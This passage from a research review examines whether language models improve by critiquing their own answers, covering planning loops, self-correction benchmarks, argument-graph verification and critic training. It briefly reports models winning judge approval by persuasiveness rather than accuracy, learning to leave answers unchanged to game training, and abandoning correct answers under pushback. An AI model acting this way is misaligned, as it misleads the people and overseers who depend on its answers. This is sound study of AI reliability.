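|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Deliveries between cities | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Deliveries, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Navigating rooms, harder set | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

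Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved on the smaller Blocksworld problems, from 68.0% to 89.5%, and GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2%. These gains are much too large to be due to chance, and they contradict any general claim that models cannot correct themselves without outside feedback. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

Most of the gain from self-critique depended on the instructions for checking. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critique prompt and measured accuracy at the end of the loop on 1,000 Blocksworld problems. First plans were correct about 56% of the time with every version of the prompt.

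| Critique prompt | Final accuracy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the rules of the problem | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three steps for checking an action | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without the request to verify each action | 57.5% | 3,400 |

With the weakest prompt, the model still reasoned about the plan before giving a verdict, but the loop barely helped. The falling number of calls suggests this was because the critic approved plans too early, which ended their review.

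Even with the full prompt, the most common mistake was approving a bad plan, and these false approvals accumulated over the rounds. Rejecting a good plan was rare, so the loop seldom turned a right answer into a wrong one. Taking a majority vote among five critiques of each plan reduced the false approvals and raised the score on the smaller Blocksworld problems to 89.3%, close to the result with the program as critic.

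Planning suits self-critique unusually well because the prompt contains the rules, each step is easy to check, and a plan is correct if every step is valid and it reaches the goal. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, so a model can be a better critic than planner. Bohnet and colleagues make a similar distinction between their tasks and the reasoning problems that Huang and colleagues used. In one version of the method, the examples in the prompt included only verdicts that matched the marking program's, which gave the model some outside help. But a version with no examples did equally well on the larger Blocksworld problems.

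Open-ended questions usually lack such explicit rules. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays, humanities essays and mathematics. A separate model, GPT-4.1, marked each answer against a checklist of about ten requirements, which was hidden from the tested models. The tested models could revise their answers for up to five turns, or stop earlier if satisfied.

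Self-review barely changed the scores. The commercial reasoning models ranged from a loss of 0.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.6, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and reached 31.3%, while GPT-5 scored 29.1%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made more noticeable gains in law. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on the whole benchmark but improved much more when it reviewed its answers to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

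When Lee and colleagues instead told the models which requirements they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90% within five turns. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. The models could therefore make the necessary revisions once they knew what was missing. But the contrast somewhat exaggerates how badly they critique their own work, because the feedback came from the same checklist used for scoring. A careful reader might also find it hard to guess all ten of an examiner's requirements.

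### Review against more attempts

Reviewing an answer several times takes several times as much computing as answering once, so a fair comparison is with another method that uses the same amount. The simplest is to sample several independent answers and take a vote. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. A single answer scored 76.7%, debate with nine responses in total scored 83.0%, and a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

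Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report the opposite ranking in *Refining Over Resampling*, which tested four small open models. Their method samples eight solutions to a problem, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then takes a vote. They compared this with a vote among eight unreviewed solutions.

| Model and test | Vote without review | Review without written critique | Full method |
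|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |

The two methods use the same number of solutions but different amounts of computing. Each of the eight solutions takes one call to write and twelve more to review, for a total of 104 calls, while the plain vote takes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give voting the same amount of computing. They show that larger samples keep repeating the same few approaches, with only about 2.5 distinct lines of reasoning among 32 solutions to competition problems. This makes it less likely that voting would do as well with equal computing, but Choi and colleagues' result on voting shows that a vote can become more accurate without any new approaches.

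Their own test of the critique step, in which the model rewrote each solution without receiving written criticism, is more informative. The small Qwen model still gained 26 points on MATH500, compared with 29 when it received criticism. Written criticism improved results in most of the tests, usually by one to five points, but most of this model's gain came from trying again with the previous solution in view.

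Bilal and colleagues explain why a second pass helps using a model from *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), whose title contradicts Huang and colleagues. In this model, an LLM has an intended answer to each question, which is right with probability λ, but with probability h the LLM slips and gives one of the other answers at random. If a question has five options, λ is 0.8 and h is 0.2, accuracy on a single attempt is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/4 = 0.65. A second pass that undid every slip would raise accuracy to 0.8.

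This helps to reconcile the two titles. Models can correct slips because their own judgement already points to the right answer. If the answer they intended is wrong, that judgement cannot correct it, and review may confirm the error. Whether an experiment finds self-correction will then depend on which kind of error is more common in the first answers.

However, the model does not show that review is better than voting. Bilal and colleagues argue that extra samples do not solve the problem because each sample can slip too. But if the intended answer to a question stays the same across samples, it appears in 80% of them and each other option in only 5%. A vote among enough samples would almost always recover the intended answer, so voting could also reach an accuracy of 0.8 without any critique.

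Bohnet and colleagues' planning study leaves a similar question open, because it compared a loop that could write up to eleven plans with a single plan. The loop's critic was good at recognising correct plans, so the loop would very probably still beat a plain vote among eleven independent attempts. But the same critic might do as well by choosing among those attempts. The experiments therefore don't show how much the loop gained from learning from bad plans rather than from recognising good ones.

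### Whether the model sees the text as its own

Some models correct an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. In one example, the model points out the mistake when the user's message gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, but ends its turn without comment when that answer appears as the start of its own reply.

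Tsui tested 14 open models that were not trained for long reasoning, using errors in trivial questions, school mathematics and harder mathematics. The blind spot is defined as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error comes from the model itself instead of the user. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

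Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but did not do so unprompted. Tsui attributes this mainly to training examples, which rarely show a model making a mistake and then fixing it. In two small models, Tsui also found that internal activity differed consistently between the user's text and the model's own. Shifting this activity towards the pattern for the user's text made the models correct more of their own errors.

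The 64.5% figure does not mean that models overlook two thirds of their mistakes in ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors, and many were ones that these models would rarely make. When Tsui collected errors that models had made naturally and presented those errors to them as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Tsui also asked the models only to continue writing, never to review anything. A self-critique loop includes a request for review, which may have some of the same effect as "Wait".

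*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) included such a request. Chen and colleagues planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and told the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong result. Chat systems label each piece of text with a role, such as user, tool, system or the model itself, and in some conditions the claim was also repeated word for word under another label. On 30 mathematics tasks, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim much more often under some labels than under others.

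| Where the claim appeared | Explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 16.7% |
| Also in plain brackets, with no role | 33.3% |
| Also as a message from the user | 43.3% |
| Also in a "memory" note from the system | 70.0% |

At least one label produced a significant increase, of 23 to 93 percentage points, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 53% to 93% on mathematics. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points, which could be chance, so repetition alone does not explain the effect. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it reject the claim less often.

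However, final answers hardly improved. The models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so relabelling mostly made the correction visible. A visible correction helps people who read the reasoning and other programs that rely on it, but this result is much weaker than a finding that role labels cause models to get answers wrong.

A second test by Chen and colleagues did find an effect on answers. They planted wrong claims in tasks that the models had already solved. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the wrong claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from the user, a tool or memory. The tasks and prompts differed from those in the first test, which may explain why the label mattered more here. One instruction to treat the memory as true raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%,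 so models do not reliably reject wrong claims from outside text either.

If models trust their own text too much, a developer could have the model review its draft in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The table gives the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, the share of planted errors it found, and F1, a score that combines the two.

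| Type of review | Findings that matched | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a new session was not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new session. Song later excluded one of the three runs of same-session review after finding that most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so they might not have been the model's own output. With that run included, the difference would have been significant.

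Reviewing in a new session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). This is relevant to loops that keep the whole conversation, because every round after the first is a repeated review in the same session. But all four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so changing sessions is at best a small part of the solution. The scores may also understate how useful the reviews were, because reviewers got no credit for finding real faults that Song had not planted.

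Models acting as judges also tend to rate their own writing above comparable text from other sources, according to research by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) that Song cites. A model that scores its own drafts in a loop could therefore rate them highly even when they are poor. In the planning experiments, the critic did approve bad plans, and these false approvals accumulated from round to round. But the experiments don't show that self-preference was the cause, because the critic might have approved the same plans from another model.

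A similar trust may explain why the models Nikeghbal and colleagues tested gave in more often to arguments presented as their own. In a self-critique loop, this trust could protect a wrong draft from criticism or give a mistaken criticism too much weight. The experiments so far do not show which effect is larger.

### Errors inside reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often check it or change direction, so they do some self-review within a single attempt. Tsui found that their blind spot was small or negative. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of planted errors when it answered directly, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% in its reasoning mode. In a small version of Chen and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the wrong claim every time, whatever the label.

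Models can also recover from planted errors without visibly correcting them. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working of four open reasoning models. On school mathematics, the three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their working, yet gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected the error in less than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 43% of cases on school mathematics and 82% on harder problems.

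Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or were ignoring the working and starting again. The effect persisted on new problems and when the researchers hid the question, which counts against both explanations. They also found a direction in the models' internal activity that was associated with recovery, and strengthening it made the models better at detecting errors.

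The models recovered from their own errors far less often. The next table covers runs on school mathematics with no planted errors. Its last two columns give percentages of all problems.

| Model | Working reached a wrong conclusion | Wrong working, right answer | Right working, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 17.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
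| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

When their working was wrong, the models gave the right answer only 5% to 11% of the time. Tsui's models caught a similar share of natural errors when the errors appeared in a user's message, although the two experiments differ in many ways. For the largest model, the final step made as many answers wrong as it corrected.

The difference between planted and natural errors is probably the most important qualification to this research. The model often would not have made the planted error itself, so it has the knowledge to reject it. A natural error in a reasoning model's conclusion has already passed whatever checks the model made while reasoning. Phan and colleagues conclude that models rarely recover from such errors, and the same explanation would fit the small gains for reasoning models in the study by Lee and colleagues. Tie and colleagues also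 found little improvement for DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, and suggest that its built-in checking leaves less for a separate review to do.

These experiments mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier. The newest model asked to review a text was Claude Opus 4.6, in Song's study. More capable models may be better critics, but their first answers will also contain fewer easy errors. To show that review helps these models, an experiment would need enough natural errors to measure repairs, enough right answers to measure damage, and a comparison with a vote that uses the same computing budget.

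## Experiments with explicit argument graphs

The models in the last section wrote the criticism and also decided what followed from it. Several recent systems divide that work between a language model, which writes the arguments, and a separate algorithm, which computes the verdict. Anyone can recompute and trace the verdict, but the gains in accuracy have been small, and they depend heavily on how the model writes the arguments and on the algorithm's starting estimate. The algorithm also uses every arrow in the argument graph and every score that a model gives it, including the wrong ones.

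### One claim through ArgLLM

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues introduced ArgLLM in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025). ArgLLM judges in three steps whether a claim is true or false. One claim they discuss is that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough.

1. The model writes an argument for the claim (milk is a traditional remedy) and an argument against it (no scientific study has confirmed that it works).
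2. In a separate prompt, the model scores each argument between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives 0.85 to the support and 0.70 to the attack, scores that Freedman and colleagues report for a different claim.
3. The DF-QuAD rule combines the scores. The support leads by 0.15, so the claim moves 15% of the way from its starting strength towards 1. A neutral start of 0.5 gives 0.575. If the model scores the claim itself at 0.7 and the rule starts there, the result is 0.745. ArgLLM calls any claim above 0.5 true.

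With a neutral starting score and one argument on each side, the algorithm labels the claim true exactly when the support scores higher than the attack, so it only compares two numbers that the model supplied. A starting score of 0.7 makes the verdict harder to change, because the attack must outscore the support by about 0.29 before the claim's score falls to 0.5.

A second level adds an argument for and an argument against each of the first two. Suppose the model scores the argument against the "no studies" argument at 0.9 and the argument for it at 0.4. The strength of the "no studies" argument then drops from 0.70 to 0.35. If the supporting argument stays at 0.85 and the claim's initial score is neutral, the claim's final score rises from 0.575 to 0.75.

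Freedman and colleagues tested this on 500 claims from each of three datasets, which cover common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical exam questions. They ran seven models on all three datasets and GPT-4o on the medical one only, for 22 combinations of model and dataset. The best of four versions of ArgLLM beat the best of three ordinary prompting methods in only six of these combinations. On the medical claims, GPT-4o scored 85% when it answered directly, 83% with one level of arguments and its own starting score, and 74% with one level of arguments and a neutral starting score.

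We can measure what the arguments add by comparing a model's confidence in the bare claim with the result of adding one level of arguments to its own starting score. On average across the 22 combinations, the arguments raise accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, with gains on misconceptions and losses on medicine. Freedman and colleagues describe ArgLLM's accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary prompting, which seems fair, and they argue for the method based on its other advantages.

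### Predicting who won a debate

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested ArgLLM on 2,186 yes/no questions from six collections of real debates. The questions included whether a reply changed the mind of the person who started an online discussion, which side gained more audience support, and whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case. They removed any statement of the outcome from the transcripts.

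In the paper's own method, Qnt-Arg, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads the transcript and each speaker's own words, then writes one argument per speaker for or against the proposed outcome. It then writes two second-level arguments for each speaker, one supporting and one attacking any of the first-level arguments. The starting estimate comes from a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

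| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek answers directly | 74.4% |
| Vote among five DeepSeek answers | 76.4% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM, one level | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg, one level | 78.3% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels | 78.4% |

The second level of the graph, which contains replies to replies, is the part that most resembles repeated self-critique. It made almost no difference, adding 0.09 points to Qnt-Arg's score (about two questions out of 2,186) and lowering ArgLLM's by a point.

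The comparison with ArgLLM is less one-sided than it looks, because Qnt-Arg had two advantages. ArgLLM started from a neutral 0.5, and it used a single score for an argument's quality and its relevance to its target, whereas Qnt-Arg scored these separately. Han and colleagues removed both advantages from the two-level version of Qnt-Arg.

| Starting estimate | Argument and arrow | Correct |
|---|---|---|
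| Decision model | scored separately | 78.4% |
| Decision model | scored together | 76.7% |
| Neutral 0.5 | scored separately | 74.8% |
| Neutral 0.5 | scored together | 72.4% |

With ArgLLM's settings, the speaker-based method still beat ArgLLM by almost eight points but did worse than asking DeepSeek directly. When DeepSeek supplied the starting estimate, Qnt-Arg scored 75.3%, lower than a vote among five of DeepSeek's answers scored. That version is the closest to self-critique, since one model supplies everything except the final calculation.

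The best evidence for leaving the verdict to an algorithm is a test that kept the arguments the same. When DeepSeek read the arguments and judged the outcome itself, it scored 73.9%. When it also received the arrows, the scores and the decision model's estimate, it scored 75.1%, more than three points below the algorithm, because it combined the information less well.

The arguments helped mainly where the decision model was unsure. When the model's confidence was at least 80%, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 wrong answers but changed 33 right answers to wrong ones. Based on the published percentages, this group contains roughly 1,270 questions, and the remaining 900 or so must have produced a net gain of about 39 correct answers. A developer could probably do better by building a graph only for questions where the model is unsure, much as Yoa and colleagues start a debate only when the leading copy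 is in doubt.

### The grounded extension in fact-checking

Han and colleagues designed a different method, Qlt-Arg, for fact-checking with retrieved documents. It treats each passage of evidence as an argument. DeepSeek identifies which pairs of passages contradict each other, and a decision model scores each passage's credibility. The more credible passage in each contradictory pair attacks the other, so the graph has no cycles. A program then computes the grounded extension, which is the set of accepted passages. DeepSeek answers the question after reading all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted passages, so the grounded extension can inform the answer but does not determine it.

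One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article below described a tear caused by vomiting. DeepSeek answered "yes" from the passages alone. The decision model scored the article's text 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline. The grounded extension therefore excluded the headline, and DeepSeek changed its answer to "no", which was correct. If the scores had been reversed, the headline would have attacked the text.

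With ten passages per question, the grounded extension accepted every passage in 73% of cases on the CONFACT test set, 82% on AVeriTeC and 94% on DeepFact-Bench. Han and colleagues therefore tried a version that uses Qlt-Arg only when the extension excludes a passage, and otherwise lets DeepSeek answer from the passages alone.

| Test set and number of passages | DeepSeek with passages | Decision model with passages | Qlt-Arg always | Qlt-Arg when something is excluded |
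|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFACT, 5 | 76.9% | 75.9% | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| CONFACT, 10 | 78.2% | 76.3% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| AVeriTeC, 5 | 76.5% | 79.5% | 75.9% | 78.0% |
| AVeriTeC, 10 | 78.0% | 80.0% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| DeepFact-Bench, 5 | 84.4% | 86.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| DeepFact-Bench, 10 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The selective version beat DeepSeek with passages in all six settings, though by only 0.2 points on CONFACT, and it beat the decision model in four. Han and colleagues arrived at the selective rule after analysing results on these same test sets, so it may do less well on new ones. Using Qlt-Arg on every question improved results on CONFACT, which consists of conflicting evidence, but worsened them on the other two test sets.

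On CONFACT with ten passages, they also varied what DeepSeek saw. Accuracy was 78.2% when it saw neither the graph's list of accepted passages nor the credibility scores. The list alone lowered accuracy to 76.7%, the scores alone gave 78.5%, and both together gave 80.3%. The list alone may have lowered accuracy because DeepSeek could not tell how narrowly a passage had been rejected.

In an earlier system, ArgRAG, the algorithm makes the final decision on retrieved evidence, using numerical strengths. In every setting, ArgRAG scored 3 to 16 points below DeepSeek with passages.

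### Removing one argument at a time

An explicit graph lets a program test which arguments a verdict depends on. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a model propose answers and argue about them. The system builds a tree of arguments for each answer, deletes one arrow at a time, and recomputes the answer's strength.

The full graph gave the milk claim a strength of 0.745, from a starting score of 0.7. Without the attack, the strength would be 0.955, so the attack lowers it by 0.21. Without the support, the strength would be 0.21 and the verdict would change to false. The claim is therefore judged true only because of the appeal to tradition, and a reader who gives tradition little weight knows to object there.

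This kind of test can't be run on a model's own account of its reasons, because deleting a sentence from an explanation doesn't show what the model would have concluded without it. The test identifies the argument that mattered to the algorithm, but it doesn't show why the model gave that argument its score.

With three copies of GPT-4o-mini, ARGORA beat the best baseline on four of seven benchmarks, tied on one and lost on two. Its largest lead was on questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 88.2% against 82.6%. Jin and colleagues describe a vote among three answers as matched for compute, but only the number of copies is the same. ARGORA's copies also write supporting and attacking arguments, which a further model call has to score, so ARGORA uses more compute and the comparison overstates its advantage.

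ARGORA can also use these deletions to change its answer. If a judge model given only the discussion prefers a different answer with enough confidence, the system looks for a single arrow whose removal would make the graph produce that answer. Under DF-QuAD, this changed accuracy by no more than half a point on any benchmark. It also weakens the explanation, because the system has edited the graph to fit a verdict reached without it.

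### When nothing survives

The grounded extension is empty exactly when every argument has at least one attacker. The graph then has no uncontested point to start from, but this does not mean that every proposal is bad.

*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) gives three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different concerns about one business client: the relationship, legal and compliance risk, and money. Each copy keeps its own record of events. When a user asks a question, each copy proposes an answer and may attack the others' answers.

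When the question was about current risk exposure, the risk copy attacked both of its rivals and neither attacked back, so only its answer survived. When the question was how to prepare for a quarterly review, every copy attacked both of the others, and the extension was empty. The system then presented all three recommendations and the objections to each, with a note that the choice depended on the team's priorities. An ordinary self-critique loop would have had to pick one recommendation or blend them.

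Whether "undecided" appears depends on how readily the model draws attacks. A copy that attacked everything would empty the extension every time, so Sadowski and Chudziak told the copies to attack only for a genuine reason. A model may also draw too few attacks. When asked whether a past discount had been a good decision, the copies drew none, and the system combined their assessments. Yet the paper gives a very similar question, whether a contract renewal was a success, as a typical case of irreconcilable answers. The copies may have really agreed about the discount, or they may have missed a conflict. We can't tell which, because the demonstration had only four questions and no measure of quality.

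*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the grounded extension's caution can leave a set of requirements incomplete. In this system, agents with different priorities negotiate the requirements for a piece of software, and the grounded extension determines which requirements survive. When the researchers added a round in which agents from separate negotiations could object to each other's proposals, some proposals attacked each other. The grounded extension then satisfied 78.3% of the applicable regulatory clauses, compared with 86.2% for a preferred extension chosen by priority. In a self-driving car example, the grounded extension dropped both sides of a conflict between speed and power use, which may be right for a safety standard but leaves the specification unfinished until a person settles the conflict.

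### Wrong and missing arrows

ArgRE's main example shows that a single missing attack in the graph can change which proposals are accepted. A safety agent proposes that a car's sensor check may take 500 milliseconds. An efficiency agent objects that the limit is 30. After two rounds of revision, they agree on a fast check within 30 milliseconds, with a slower one running in the background. Under a fixed rule, each revision attacks only the version it replaces, so the final version attacks the second but not the first. Everything that attacks the first version is itself defeated, so the original 500-millisecond proposal returns to the grounded extension.

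Cheng and colleagues defend this outcome as preserving the original intent behind the requirement, and a later step merges the two versions. The outcome looks more like the result of a missing arrow in the input graph, which the algorithm processed correctly. If the final version also attacked the first, only the final version and the agreement to it would remain, as the paper's diagram shows.

These systems mostly avoid asking a model to discover attacks. ArgLLM asks for an attacking argument and automatically records the reply as an attack, even if it is irrelevant to the claim. A low score can limit an irrelevant argument's effect, but confusing an attack with a support is worse. If the milk graph recorded "no scientific study has confirmed that it works" as a support, the claim's score would rise from 0.745 to 0.99.

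ArgRE does let a model look for conflicts between separate negotiations, and keeps those the model reports with enough confidence. The threshold of 0.85 used in the main experiments produced no arrows. A threshold of 0.50 produced 18 in the self-driving case. Cheng and colleagues did not check which of the 18 were real conflicts, so the right threshold is unclear.

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* goes further by having a model classify each pair of arguments in a debate as attack, support or unrelated. Later arguments can attack earlier ones, but not the reverse. This matches the order people speak in, but it rules out mutual attacks like the one in the Nixon example. The system also raises an argument's starting score when the model can predict its wording from the preceding text, which could penalise a correct objection that nobody expected.

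Some checks on graphs are easier. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on argument graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts, and on versions of those graphs damaged in four ways, such as deleting a required field or adding a circular chain of support. The model reviewed each graph three times and noticed the fault at least once in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of damage. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and it gave different verdicts on identical input for 6.2% of the undamaged graphs. One kind of false objection came from reading a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it.

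A short program found all of these faults in about a millisecond, with no false alarms. Bąba and Chudziak conclude that programs should check whatever they can decide exactly, and that models should judge only the rest. The rest includes whether a passage really attacks a claim. Their experiment does not measure how well models judge this, and a model that scores high at spotting damaged graphs may still judge it badly. They also point out that nothing in ArgLLM checks its scores or the signs of its arrows.

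The same division of labour applies to computing the verdict. In *Argumentation Computation with Large Language Models*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) gave models random graphs of 6 to 25 arguments and asked for the grounded extension. GPT-4o, prompted to work step by step, got it exactly right 54% of the time. A version of Llama 3 trained on 60,000 examples with worked explanations reached 95%. Current models would probably do much better than GPT-4o, but there is little reason to rely on them for this, because a program that applies the defence rule F until nothing changes always gets the right answer.

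### Reading arguments inside the model

The arguments in all of these graphs were written down by a model, and they may differ from whatever produced its answer. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) instead looks for something like arguments inside the model as it judges a statement true or false.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for each word or part of a word. Chen and colleagues convert the numbers for the last few words of the prompt into leanings towards "True" or "False", and treat each leaning as an argument. Neighbouring arguments support each other if they lean the same way and attack each other if they lean opposite ways. An update rule then passes their strengths upwards to a final verdict. As Chen and colleagues say, "argument" is a metaphor here, since none of these numbers expresses a reason.

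The verdict matched the model's actual answer 84% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 92% for Mistral-7B and 97% for Llama-2-13B. Averaging the leanings gave 80%, 91% and 90%, so the graph structure added at most seven points. Adding more connections made the match worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not significantly more faithful than simpler ways of reading a model's layers. A high match also shows only that the graph predicts the model's answer, which the model might reach in a different way.

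More usefully, a classifier using features of these graphs could tell false answers from true ones, with an average score of 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An existing detector that reads the layers directly scored the same. Disagreement among the middle layers contributed most to the classifier. A self-critique loop could perhaps use such a signal to select answers for review, without relying on the model's stated confidence. Chen and colleagues did not test that use, and the signal does not indicate what the right answer is.

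### The case for contestability

Defenders of explicit graphs argue that the graphs are worth having even if accuracy stays the same, because people can contest the result. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, ArgLLM wrongly judged a claim false. A user who noticed that the attacking argument was fallacious could lower its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which would change the verdict to true.

They prove that such changes work in a predictable direction. Under DF-QuAD, adding an argument or raising its score never weakens the claim if the path from the argument to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and never strengthens it if the number is odd. The proof covers trees, in which each argument reaches the claim by only one path, so it excludes graphs like the one Ganguly and colleagues found, in which strengthening an argument first strengthens the claim and then weakens it. Under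 DF-QuAD the change may also have no effect, but under quadratic energy it always has some.

To challenge an answer from ArgLLM, a user has to change an argument's score, add a new argument, or alter an arrow. The change is recorded, and its effect follows a rule that someone else can check, which is an advantage for decisions that an auditor or a court may later examine. Conversation with a model offers no comparable procedure, and Saadat and Nemzer found that a model may abandon a right answer when simply told that it is wrong.

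The graph does not make the original scores more trustworthy. It shows how a score of 0.9 led to the verdict "false", but not why the model assigned 0.9. A user can also move a correct verdict in the wrong direction as predictably as they can fix an incorrect one.

There is little evidence that argument graphs help people. Three raters gave ArgRE 4.32 out of 5 for how well it justified 21 requirements, and gave a version without the graph 3.07. But they saw the graph and its supporting records for ArgRE, and only the final list of requirements for the other version, so ArgRE was almost certain to score higher. The raters also had low agreement with each other (0.33, where 1 is perfect). ArgRE covered 84.7% of the regulatory clauses and the version without the graph covered 98.2%, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Jin and colleagues leave user tests to future work,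 as do Sadowski and Chudziak.

How useful the graph is depends on who reads it. An expert who spots a bad argument can see exactly where to correct it, and so can provide the outside check that the system lacks. Someone who asked the question because they didn't know the answer has little basis for changing a 0.9 to a 0.5.

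## Training models to criticise, and judging the criticism

Most of the self-review experiments described earlier used models that had not been trained for the task. Training can change both the keep rate and the repair rate, so a loop that used to lower accuracy may start to raise it. Models learn to review their own work better when the reward depends on whether answers are correct. If the reward depends on a judge's opinion instead, a model can also earn it by becoming more persuasive, and in several recent experiments the judge's approval rose much faster than accuracy.

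### Rewarding the second answer

Early attempts to train self-correction often had a model imitate cases in which it had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics and found that the model learned to fix its old mistakes but not the new ones it made after training. It could also learn to leave every answer alone. One version scored 55.0% both before and after review, and review changed no answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

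Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a model can earn full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. In the first, only a right second answer earns reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can increase its reward only by revising. In the second, both answers earn reward, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. SCoRe uses the answer key only during training. At test time, the model reads that there "might be an error" in its solution, whether or not there is one.

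The last three columns of the table come from applying the accuracy recurrence in the section on fallible critics to the shares of answers that changed.

| Method | First answer | After review | Keep rate | Repair rate | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 70.0% | 9.7% | 24% |
| Madaan and colleagues' prompts, no training | 52.8% | 51.8% | 92.0% | 6.8% | 46% |
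| Imitation of wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 93.1% | 11.3% | 62% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 97.7% | 14.5% | 86% |

Before SCoRe training, review lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics by 11.2 points, and afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point gain, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. On programming problems, where one review after SCoRe raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, the larger change was in how many wrong answers it corrected. The implied ceilings are speculative, since Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of review and warn that later rounds may work less well.

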